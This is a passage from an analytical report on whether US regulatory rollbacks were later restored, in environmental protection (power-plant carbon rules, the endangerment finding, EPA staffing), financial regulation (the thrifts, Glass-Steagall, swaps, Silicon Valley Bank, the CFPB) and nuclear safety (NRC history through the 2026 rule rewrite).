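| Greenhouse gas limits for cars | Agency rule, 2020 | Stricter limits by agency rule, 2021 |
| Methane limits for oil and gas producers | Agency rule, 2020 | Congress cancelled the rollback in 2021; stricter agency rule, 2023 |
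| Legal finding behind mercury limits for power plants | Agency rule, 2020 | Restored by agency rule, 2023 |

Five of the eight protections were fully restored within about four years of Joe Biden's election, two were partly restored and one was not restored. But these are famous cases, which attract lawsuits and campaign promises, so the share restored among all of the nearly 100 rollbacks was probably lower.

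The Trump administration's losses in court helped Biden's officials, who didn't have to repeal rules that judges had already struck down. But the Supreme Court limited which protections they could restore. In 2023 it ruled that the Clean Water Act covers only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger waters. Restoring much of the protection lost in 2020 therefore requires a new federal statute or action by the states.

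Two pipelines show how much timing can matter. The Trump administration approved both Keystone XL and Dakota Access in 2017. Biden cancelled the Keystone permit on his first day in office, while the pipeline was still unfinished, and the developer abandoned the project. Dakota Access had been carrying oil since 2017 and kept operating.

The EPA's ability to enforce its rules recovered less than the rules did. SEJ's *EPA Enforcement Budget Even Lower Than Under Trump, Group Says* reports an analysis which found that the agency's fiscal 2022 budget for enforcement and compliance, adjusted for inflation, was the lowest in 11 years and below Trump-era levels. By the definition used here, bringing back a strict rule without enough inspectors to enforce it may be only a partial restoration.

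Some of the restored protections have since been removed again. In February 2026, the EPA repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, including the car limits restored in 2021, which had lasted a little over four years. Those limits would have counted as a success in a tally that ended in 2024.

### The Clean Power Plan

Carbon limits for power plants had the most complicated history of the eight. After a climate bill failed in Congress in 2010, Barack Obama's administration turned to the Clean Air Act. Brookings calls the act an awkward fit, because Congress had designed its remedies for local concentrations of pollution. The Clean Power Plan of 2015 gave each state a target for carbon dioxide from its existing plants. The EPA set the targets by assuming that utilities could run coal plants more efficiently and replace some coal power with gas, wind and solar.

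The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, before any lower court had ruled on it. Trump's EPA repealed it in June 2019 and replaced it with a rule that required only efficiency improvements at coal plants. On January 19, 2021, the day before Biden took office, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) struck down both the repeal and the replacement.

In principle, that could have revived the 2015 plan. But its deadlines had passed, and cheap gas and renewables had already cut the industry's emissions to about the plan's 2030 target. Biden's EPA asked the court to keep the old plan out of effect while it wrote a new one. The Supreme Court took up the case anyway and held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that the agency could not base its limits on a shift from coal to other sources. The court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency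 needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance.

The next version, finished in April 2024, relied on equipment at the plants. Coal plants planning to run into 2039 or later would have to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide starting in 2032. *EPA Power Repeal Tests Clean Air Act Limits* (Jones, 2026) reported that the EPA repealed most of the 2024 standards on September 14, 2026, effective November 16. The agency estimated that the repeal would save $310 billion through 2047. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, projected that it would cause up to 84,000 premature deaths over the same period. Democratic-led states and cities were challenging the repeal, according to *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants* (Sorg, 2026).

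In the eleven years after 2015, the federal government issued three rules on carbon from existing power plants, but none was in force long enough to make any plant cut its emissions. On paper, a protection was removed in 2019 and restored in 2024, but emissions fell a good deal anyway, for reasons that had little to do with the rules.

### The turn since 2025

The second Trump administration moved faster and aimed at the legal basis for regulation. In March 2025 the EPA announced 31 deregulatory actions, and *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health* lists some of them. They included weaker limits on soot and mercury, but the most far-reaching was the plan to withdraw the endangerment finding.

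The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in its judgment, endangers public health or welfare. In 2009 the agency found that six greenhouse gases did. That finding obliged it to regulate vehicles, and it made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas. If the finding is revoked, the duty to regulate ends, and a later administration has to make the finding again before it can set vehicle standards for those gases.

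The EPA proposed the repeal in August 2025 and published it on February 18, 2026, together with the repeal of all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the agency argued that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover pollutants without direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. In its proposal, the agency had also called the science too uncertain, citing a report by five outside scientists recruited by the Energy Department. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department's use of these scientists had broken the law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced.

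How long the repeal lasts depends most on the argument about legal authority. If the courts uphold the repeal only because the agency explained it well enough, a future administration could reverse it through a new rulemaking. But if they agree that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover greenhouse gases, no future administration could regulate those gases under the act unless Congress changed it.

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on the day of publication, and 24 states and a dozen cities and counties sued in March. In August the D.C. Circuit still had not scheduled written arguments on the main questions, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. The case was still pending on November 19, according to Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026).

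Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at Bracewell, says a favorable ruling from the D.C. Circuit could be the worst outcome for Trump's officials, who want the Supreme Court to decide (Bracewell, 2026). Presumably, the justices would have less reason to take a case the government had already won, which would leave the larger question open for the next president.

Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *The legal reasoning behind the endangerment rescission*, call this repeal "largely unwanted by industry". One likely reason is that federal regulation helps protect companies from lawsuits. In October 2026 the Supreme Court heard a case in which Boulder, Colorado, wants oil companies to pay for climate damage under state law. The companies argue that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, rules out such claims. That defense could be harder to make if the act doesn't cover greenhouse gases.

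The agency has also shrunk much faster than it did under Gorsuch. Its workforce fell by about a quarter in eight months, from 16,155 employees in January 2025 to 12,198 that September, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPA Staffing Fact Sheet* (2026). The network campaigns for a larger agency, but it takes both numbers from official sources. EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026) gives a planned workforce of 12,312 for fiscal 2026, the lowest since 1984. The number of staff paid from the science budget fell most sharply, from 2,042 in fiscal 2025 to a planned 1,174. The agency's independent research office no longer exists, and *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026) describes its replacement as a unit inside the administrator's office.

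Congress didn't order these cuts. The administration asked for a 55% cut to the agency's 2026 budget, but Congress cut operating funds by about 4%. It also required the agency to "maintain staffing levels in order to fulfill the mission and statutory obligations", but it set no number, and the workforce stayed near its low. For 2027 the administration has requested $4.2 billion, less than half of the $8.8 billion enacted for 2026.

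This turn counts as unfinished because it is less than two years old, short of even the four-year mark, and the most important lawsuits are undecided.

### What held and what gave way

None of the four attempts repealed a major environmental statute, and the statutes have limited what officials could loosen. In 2001, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, as *Children's Environmental Health* explains. An administration therefore can't relax the soot limit because of its cost. In November 2025 Trump's officials instead asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the limit, which Biden's EPA had tightened. The court refused in June 2026 and also rejected challenges from Republican-led states and business groups, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*.

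Statutes gave much less protection against rollbacks where Congress had never dealt with the problem directly. Congress wrote detailed provisions on lead, soot and hazardous waste, but the rules on carbon from power plants depended on what judges thought a 1970 law allowed. Those rules have changed with almost every administration since 2015. In 2022, Congress passed a large climate law without any Republican votes. The law relied mainly on subsidies, and a Republican Congress ended many of them three years later.

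States have kept many of these cases going in court, and some have rules of their own. They are less dependable as a replacement for the EPA, because many rely on its money. Grants to states and tribes make up almost four-fifths of the proposed cut to the EPA's 2027 budget. State pollution agencies had already gone through a decade of cuts by 2019, when the Environmental Integrity Project's *The Thin Green Line* found that the EPA had lost 2,699 positions over the same period.

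Public support for environmental protection helped to defeat Gorsuch and the riders, partly because it came from voters of both parties. Opinion is now much more divided by party, at least on climate. *Environmental policy and equity prices* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 83% of Democrats said that climate change was having at least some effect where they lived, while 62% of Republicans saw little or none. The rollbacks of 2017 to 2020 did not lead to bipartisan laws like those of 1984 and 1986. Biden's administration restored protections mostly through agency rules, which a later president could reverse.

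Staffing has been the part of environmental regulation most vulnerable to rollback in every period. A president can cut it without changing a statute, courts rarely intervene, and it takes years to rebuild. Between 1983 and 1987 the EPA added about 650 people a year. At that rate, it would need about six years to return from its September 2025 headcount to its January 2025 level. The agency has grown faster, adding nearly 2,000 people in fiscal 1990, but that took a Congress and a president who both wanted it to be larger.

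## What became of rollbacks in financial regulation?

Governments tend to tighten financial regulation after a crash and loosen it as memories fade. The law professor John Coffee calls this pattern the "regulatory sine curve" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*. If he is right, financial rules will usually weaken between crises, and governments will restore them only after another crash.

### How the curve works

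Coffee's explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, cohesive groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. Millions of people benefit from safer banks, but each has too little at stake to study capital rules. Banks are few and rich, and they can send former regulators to argue their case. A crash changes the balance for a while, because public anger gives politicians a reason to organize the people who lost money. Congress passes a reform and the public moves on, but the banks keep lobbying to weaken it. Agencies then write the detailed rules hesitantly, enforcement slackens, and eventually Congress cuts back the statute.

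Protection against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, has especially few defenders. Coffee points out that even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, since stricter rules can reduce lending and employment.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, told regulators to restrain bonuses that encouraged bankers to take excessive risks. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) describes how the effort stalled. A draft rule in 2011 would largely have let each big bank's board decide which of its traders were covered. The agencies adopted neither that draft nor a new version in 2016. The Trump administration then shelved the project, but most of the delay had happened under Barack Obama, who had signed the act.

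The timing of the curve is much less regular than its name suggests. The American banking and securities laws of the 1930s lasted about 50 years with little change, whereas Congress and the regulators began loosening Dodd-Frank within a few years. Coffee thinks the crash of 1929 produced more vivid villains who better matched the reforms. Few voters care how large a bank should be before it faces extra supervision. Coffee may well be right, but a curve that can turn down after two years or after fifty is little help in predicting when a rollback will come.

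In 2018 the European Union seemed better protected against rollbacks. No single party can dominate it as one can dominate Congress, so no single election can change the direction of the European Commission. Lobbyists who win over one national leader still have to persuade the others. This division of power had also made Europe slower to pass reforms. Coffee suspected, though, that Europe might be at an earlier stage of the same cycle. That suspicion gained some support in 2024 and 2025, when the Commission twice postponed new capital rules for banks' trading, citing delays in other countries.

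Policies in the referendum data lasted because nobody was still working to change them once attention faded. Fading attention has the opposite effect on financial protections because their opponents never stop working to remove them. This should make protections unusually fragile and their removal unusually durable, at least until a crash.

### Ten booms and crashes

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018) covers ten financial booms and crashes, from Britain's South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the American, Irish and Spanish crises that began in the late 2000s. In almost every case, governments loosened rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash. Sweden in the 1990s fitted this pattern least well. It had deregulated before its crisis, but Dagher found little sign that supervision had weakened or that private interests had dictated the deregulation.

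The South Sea Company promoted Britain's Bubble Act in June 1720 to hold back rival companies and keep its own share price up. After the company's shares crashed, Parliament kept the act's restrictions on forming companies for about a century. Following lobbying by investors in new companies, it repealed them in June 1825, near the top of another boom, and a panic followed within months.

Governments usually lost power after crashes, and their successors often campaigned on stricter regulation. Using World Bank surveys from 2001 to 2011, Dagher also found that countries tightened regulation more after banking crises that cost the public more. He warns that this evidence is limited because regulation is hard to measure.

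Lobbying may not be the whole explanation. Dagher suggests that if voters and politicians share investors' optimism, even an honest government will think strict rules do more harm than good, and will change its mind after a crash. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) adds elections to this account, with a model in which competent politicians take risks with regulation partly as a signal to voters.

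The ten cases can't show how often rolled-back rules are later restored. Dagher drew most of them from a well-known list of great bubbles, so every boom in the sample ended in a crash, and deregulation without memorable consequences is missing. The study is therefore good evidence that crashes bring tighter rules, but it can't reliably show how often loosened rules lead to a crash.

### Four American turns

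The table covers four American rollbacks since 1980 and splits two of them because their parts had different outcomes. Thrifts, also called savings and loans, are lenders that traditionally took in savings and made home loans. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults.

| What the government loosened | Instrument | After 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
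|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and lending limits for thrifts | Statutes of 1980 and 1982; agency rules | Still loose, with some new limits on growth | Restored by the laws of 1989 and 1991 | Still restored |
| Ceilings on deposit interest rates | Statute, 1980 | Partly phased out | Not restored | Not restored |
| Separation of commercial and investment banking | Statute, 1999 | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored, apart from a narrower limit on trading |
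| Authority to regulate swaps | Statute, 2000 | Not restored | Largely restored by statute, with rules still to come | Largely restored |
| Stricter standards for mid-sized banks | Statute, 2018; agency rule, 2019 | Not restored | Due in 2028 | Due in 2038 |
| Bank capital rules and consumer protection | Agency rules, staffing and statutes since 2025 | Due in 2029 | Due in 2035 | Due in 2045 |

### The thrifts

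By 1980 high interest rates were ruining thrifts, which earned low fixed rates on old home loans while savers demanded much higher rates on their deposits. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, 415 thrifts were insolvent by the end of 1982. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the separate fund that insured thrift deposits had only $6.3 billion.

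The government let the troubled thrifts keep operating and loosened the rules, hoping they would grow out of trouble. The 1980 law began phasing out the ceilings on deposit interest, raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and let federally chartered thrifts lend to property developers. The 1982 law removed the limit on loans relative to a property's value, so a developer could borrow the full appraised value. Regulators also cut the capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 3% and accepted generous accounting. Under the special terms for new thrifts, owners who put in $2 million could build an institution with $1.3 billion in assets within a year.

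Some states went further, and California let its thrifts invest in real estate without limit. Total thrift assets grew by 56% in three years. Some of the money went into casinos and windmill farms, but the FDIC history concludes that loans to developers were probably the main cause of failures after 1982. The thrifts' owners kept the profits from successful projects, while the insurance fund repaid depositors when projects failed.

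Regulators began to tighten the rules in late 1984, two years after the second law, against bitter opposition from the industry, the Reagan administration and some members of Congress. The industry also fought attempts in 1986 and 1987 to give the insurance fund enough money to close failed thrifts. The crisis barely came up in the 1988 presidential campaign. George H. W. Bush announced a rescue plan in February 1989, less than three weeks after taking office.

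The law Congress passed that August abolished the thrifts' regulator and its insurance fund, paid for the cleanup and raised capital requirements. In 1991 Congress added what Federal Reserve History's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991* calls "prompt corrective action", which requires regulators to step in as a bank's capital falls. As with hazardous waste in 1984, Congress responded to years of official inaction by taking away some of the regulators' discretion. Protection returned seven to nine years after the laws that weakened it, and in some respects it was stronger than before.

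The cleanup cost just over $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. The difference between that total and the $25 billion from 1983 doesn't measure the cost of delay, because the 1983 figure covers only thrifts that were already insolvent and neither figure is adjusted for inflation. Reischauer (1991), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, cited a study finding that closing thrifts as they became insolvent could have halved the federal cost. If the same share applied to the final bill, delay cost about $80 billion.

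Delay appealed to officials because it kept the losses out of the current budget. Woodward (1993), an economist on the House Budget Committee's Republican staff, wrote that some people who urged leniency wanted the costs to fall "on someone else's watch".

However, regulators made capital rules stricter for commercial banks in the 1980s while thrifts were getting easier ones, as another chapter of the FDIC history records. A study that treated all of finance as one field could miss both changes.

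### The laws of 1999 and 2000

The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 kept commercial banks, which take deposits, out of most investment banking, such as selling new shares and bonds for companies. Congress repealed the main barriers in 1999, but the rollback had begun more than a decade earlier, when the Federal Reserve started loosening them. A 1990 article, cited in a footnote in the FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation*, already described the process as repeal by regulators and judges.

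In December 2000 Congress exempted most privately negotiated swaps from federal regulation. The government had not closely supervised this market before, so the law mainly removed its power to start doing so. Over the next few years the insurer AIG sold huge amounts of protection against defaults on mortgage-related investments. In September 2008 it could not meet the resulting demands for cash, and the government rescued it.

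Less than ten years after the swaps law passed, Dodd-Frank reversed much of it. Standardized swaps now generally have to go through a clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller and collects money from both in advance, and dealers have to report their trades. But Coffee notes that American banks avoided some of the rules by trading through foreign subsidiaries. Awrey and Judge write in *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* that clearing has also concentrated the market in a few institutions whose failure could be dangerous. Even so, the protection is clearly stronger than it was in 2000.

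The separation of commercial and investment banking never came back, although both parties endorsed some version of it in their 2016 platforms. Dodd-Frank included a much narrower measure, the Volcker rule, which stops banks from trading securities for their own profit and from owning hedge funds. It took effect only in 2015, and by 2018 regulators were proposing to loosen it. Coffee supports the rule but concedes that the activities it bars did not cause the 2008 crisis.

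The same crash followed both laws, so it can't by itself explain why Congress later treated them differently. AIG's losses could be traced directly to the swaps exemption. The crash's link to the repeal of Glass–Steagall was weaker, because Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were investment banks that had never merged with a large commercial bank. The rescue also depended on mergers that Glass–Steagall would have obstructed. JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch, so by 2009 separating commercial and investment banking again would have meant breaking up companies that the government had just helped to create.

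Whether deregulation lasted in this case depends on whether we count the laws of 1999 and 2000 as one turn or two. As a single turn, they were partly reversed after about ten years. But if we count them separately, one was largely reversed and the other has lasted for more than a quarter of a century.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank imposed stricter standards on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 Congress, with support from many Democrats, raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to individual banks above $100 billion. According to Coffee, about two dozen banks were no longer automatically subject to the standards. He warned that Countrywide, the mortgage lender at the center of the 2008 crisis, would have fallen within the exempted range. In 2019 the Federal Reserve eased its own rules for many of these banks, going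 further than the law required.

Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold, had $209 billion in assets by the end of 2022. Most of its deposits came from technology companies and were far above the insurance limit. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced a large loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the morning after.

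In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to control obvious risks, and then its own supervisors, for being slow to recognize the problems and to act. It also found that the changes made after the 2018 law had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. In December 2022, the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets that the earlier rules required.

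The review said the old rules would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have saved it. An extra stress test might have missed the danger, because the Federal Reserve's tests had concentrated on recessions with falling interest rates. Michael Barr, who led the review, already favored stricter rules, and Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that her colleagues had not reviewed his conclusions. The shortfall in easily sold assets is the strongest part of the case against the rollback, because it rests on a specific requirement that the Federal Reserve had removed.

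In July 2023 Barr and other regulators proposed capital rules that would have raised requirements for large banks by about 16% overall. Banks with more than $100 billion in assets would also have had to count losses on some bonds they had not yet sold. The industry campaigned hard against the plan, including with television advertisements. In September 2024 Barr outlined a revised version that would have raised requirements for the biggest banks by about 9%, but the agencies never issued it. He stepped down as head of supervision in February 2025.

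If regulation followed the sine curve, a bank failure this large should have brought new legislation. One reason it didn't may be that the public lost so little. The government protected every depositor, including those above the insurance limit, and charged other banks for the cost of covering uninsured deposits. That fits Dagher's finding that expensive crises bring more regulation. A successful rescue may therefore make it less likely that rolled-back rules are restored.

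### Since 2025

The second Trump administration has loosened bank capital rules and consumer protection. In November 2025 regulators relaxed a limit on how much the eight largest American banks can borrow, effective April 2026. Banks had complained that the limit discouraged them from holding safe government bonds. Regulators estimated that the change would lower capital requirements by less than 2% for the parent companies, but by more than 25% for the subsidiaries that take deposits. Most of the money freed in the subsidiaries can't go to shareholders, because the parent companies still face other capital requirements.

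The cuts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank created, went much deeper. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop nearly all work, and in April the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. Lawsuits delayed the dismissals. An appeals panel sided with the administration in August, but in December the full court set that decision aside and agreed to rehear the case.

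In May 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule limiting overdraft charges at large banks, and in July it cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%. A later director could restart investigations fairly quickly, but only Congress can raise the cap, and the bureau can't reissue the overdraft rule in substantially the same form.

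The bureau has recovered once before. In 2018 Coffee described it as being in a "deep freeze" under Trump's first appointee, and Congress repealed its policy on car loans that year. After Joe Biden took office, a new director revived enforcement and wrote new rules, including the one on overdrafts. This took only a change of president, not a financial crisis, because the statute, the funding and most of the staff were still in place. Any future recovery will start with less funding, and the staff may be gone.

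### Erosion or correction?

Weakening some post-crisis rules may be a sensible correction. *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, by the law professor Roberta Romano, traces the act's costly implementation to its political origins. Awrey and Judge summarize her broader view as that legislatures react impulsively to a crisis and often pass laws that calm the public without fixing the underlying problem. *Revisiting Dodd-Frank*, from the Mercatus Center, a research group that favors free markets, objects that the act gave more power to the same regulators who had missed the last crisis. It warns that if they make a mistake now, every bank that followed their instructions will share it. The center does not want to return to the pre-2008 rules either.

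Coffee accepts part of this argument. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, regulators required companies to have their internal controls audited, and the audits proved too expensive for small firms. Regulators relaxed the requirement in 2006, and Congress exempted many newer companies in 2012. Coffee also thinks Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold was probably too low.

*Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (2013) argues that tightening rules during or just after a crisis can further reduce lending that has already collapsed, and that regulation should work against the business cycle. By that standard, governments are often too strict after a crash, but they are also wrong to loosen rules during a boom. By the same standard, 2018 was a poor year to ease banks' capital rules, since Coffee expected banks to pay shareholders more than they earned for the first time since 2008.

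Experts still disagree about what the rules achieved, so it is hard to say how much of their erosion has corrected an overshoot. Awrey and Judge note that almost a decade after Dodd-Frank, one measure of systemic risk was higher than in 2008. But overshoot can't explain what happened to the limits on bankers' bonuses. They never took effect, so nobody could have learned from experience that they were too strict.

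Congress had a reasonable case for raising the threshold from $50 billion in the 2018 law, but it seems to have raised it too far. A $100 billion threshold would have freed many of the same banks, and Silicon Valley Bank, which passed $100 billion in 2020, would have come back under the stricter standards before it failed.

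## What became of swings in nuclear regulation?

Financial rules usually weaken between crises, but the long swings in nuclear regulation have more often begun with a tightening after an accident or a referendum. The loosening often came twenty years or more later.

Whether a government allows nuclear reactors is a separate question from how strictly it regulates their safety. The United States never banned new reactors nationally, yet its utilities ordered none for about thirty years after 1978. Japan has let reactors return since 2015, but under much stricter safety rules than before. Combining the two questions would hide cases like Japan's, though opponents of nuclear power might say that a ban is the strictest safety rule.

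### The split of 1974 and the accident of 1979

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission two jobs, promoting the industry and regulating it. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes how these jobs conflicted two years later over Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned near Detroit. The commission's chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although the safety review was unfinished. The commission then issued the construction permit, even though its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, without releasing radiation.

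In October 1974 Gerald Ford signed a law that separated regulating nuclear safety from promoting nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety the following January, and another agency, soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over promotion. According to a history published by the NRC (2025), the NRC and the Energy Department both survived efforts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

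Regulation was already getting stricter before the split. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, as applications increased much faster than staff and more opponents contested the applications. A court ruling in the early 1970s then required an environmental review for every license, which added about two years to the decisions then pending.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A commission appointed by Jimmy Carter criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety. The NRC issued no new operating licenses until February 1980. It stationed two inspectors permanently at every plant and tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978.

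### Did the strict years protect people or stop construction?

Donald Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), blames the nuclear industry's stagnation on the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the cost. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since then have entered commercial operation.

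The dates fit that explanation poorly. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and the NRC can only authorize plants that someone proposes. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, while labor and borrowing had become more expensive. Some builders were also incompetent. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a project where workers had to reinstall one section of piping seventeen times.

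Even so, the rules slowed plants already under construction. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor went from construction permit to operating license in six years, but the second, which got its permit in 1974, took thirteen. Weak demand may explain part of that gap. New emergency cooling requirements in the 1970s had already closed one plant and forced long redesigns at others. Companies can plan for strict rules they know about in advance, so much of the damage probably came from rules that changed during construction.

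The argument for the strict years is that they made the surviving plants safer. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits the NRC's reforms between 1979 and 1985 with helping to make nuclear power a relatively safe business. No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since, but meltdowns are so rare that this is weak evidence. If each reactor had a 1-in-10,000 chance of melting down every year, a fleet of 100 would have a 64% chance of getting through 45 years without a meltdown. Halving the risk would raise that to 80%, so a clean record is likely with or without the improvement.

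Reliability is easier to measure. American reactors ran just over 60% of the time in the 1980s, less than reactors in France, Japan or Germany. By 2000, they ran more than 90% of the time. Strict oversight evidently didn't stop operators from improving, although utilities also had their own reasons to keep expensive plants running.

### Lighter oversight in 2000

By the 1990s the main complaint was that inspectors spent too much time on trivial violations. Consultants hired by several utilities reported in 1994 that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and that 41% of the plant employees they surveyed had seen the NRC retaliate when someone refused. In 1998 Joe Colvin, who led the industry's trade association, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency's procedures were "overly prescriptive", according to Newswise's *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry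 Resources from Safety Focus*. The NRC (1998) noted in its testimony that Congress's auditors and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, were accusing it of the opposite fault.

Pete Domenici, a Republican senator allied with the industry, threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. In June 1998 the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, publicly opposed a Senate plan for major cuts (Jackson (1998), in *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The eventual reduction was much smaller. In February 1999 the NRC (1999) planned for 2,810 staff in fiscal 2000, 175 (about 6%) fewer than in 1998.

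The new approach was "risk-informed", meaning that the agency would estimate which failures were most likely to cause a serious accident and concentrate on those. *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, a report by Congress's auditors, gives the example of a plant with about 635 valves and 33 pumps. The operator and the NRC would focus mainly on the ones that mattered most for safety.

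In 2000, after trials at eight reactors, the NRC adopted this method for inspections under the name Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors now grade each problem by its importance to safety, and the agency responds more strongly to worse grades. The change loosened regulation by giving operators more freedom in how they met the requirements and reducing enforcement over minor ones. It is less clear whether the public lost any protection. The industry praised the change, but so did a former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists.

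The NRC's new oversight system faced a serious test in March 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressurized coolant. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have found the damage sooner, and its inspector general later concluded that the owner's finances had influenced that decision. The agency ordered stricter inspections of vessel lids but kept the oversight system, which was still in place in 2020.

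### The Fukushima orders and the vote of 2019

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three of them melted down. A year later the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators for use if all normal power failed, and to install better instruments in their spent fuel pools. It also required more reliable vents on reactors similar to Fukushima's. The agency asked every plant to recalculate how severe a flood or earthquake it might face, and some of the new estimates exceeded what the plant was designed to withstand.

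The commission voted 3–2 in January 2019 to make most of the emergency measures permanent. But the majority removed a draft requirement that plants protect the emergency equipment against newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards, and chose to decide plant by plant whether to require more. This weakened the rule only partially, since plants kept the pumps and generators and the removed requirement had never taken effect. Later commissions, including one with a Democratic chairman, did not restore it.

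### The rewriting of the rules since 2024

Both parties had come to support nuclear power before the current rewriting of nuclear regulations began. The Democrats endorsed it in their 2020 platform for the first time since 1972. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act by overwhelming margins. The act lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors, gave the NRC more freedom in hiring and pay, and told the agency to adopt a mission statement under which it would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power. The NRC kept its legal duty to protect public health and safety. Such broad bipartisan support should make the act hard to undo.

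Trump's order went much further than the act. It gave the NRC 18 months to revise its regulations wholesale, set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and called for staff cuts, though licensing teams could grow. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. Geiger (2026) notes in *The transformation of the NRC* that no president had dismissed a sitting commissioner before, and that the Supreme Court has since upheld the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies.

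The 18 months ran out in November 2026 with much of the work unfinished. Ho Nieh, whom Trump had made chairman in January, had already said final rules would keep appearing well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). In a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats put the scale of the rewrite at 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents.

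The rules finished that autumn mostly concern procedure. Companies can now support an application with test results from Energy Department or military reactors, though they must still show that their own design meets the NRC's requirements (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Another rule is meant to settle most contested hearings in about a year (Newsroom America). In November the NRC limited the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). This is the committee whose doubts about Fermi 1 the government ignored in 1956. Longstreth and colleagues favor the narrower role because the committee had been spending time on familiar designs.

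The NRC's July 2026 proposal on radiation matters more for safety. The current rules set a maximum dose and also require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" below it, so a plant whose workers receive a fifth of the legal limit must still look for practical ways to reduce their exposure. The proposal would replace this duty with set precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, quotes Nieh as saying that the exposure standards themselves aren't changing. In their letter, the Democrats object that the proposal would let some workers average their doses over several years and let operators request higher limits for the public in certain circumstances.

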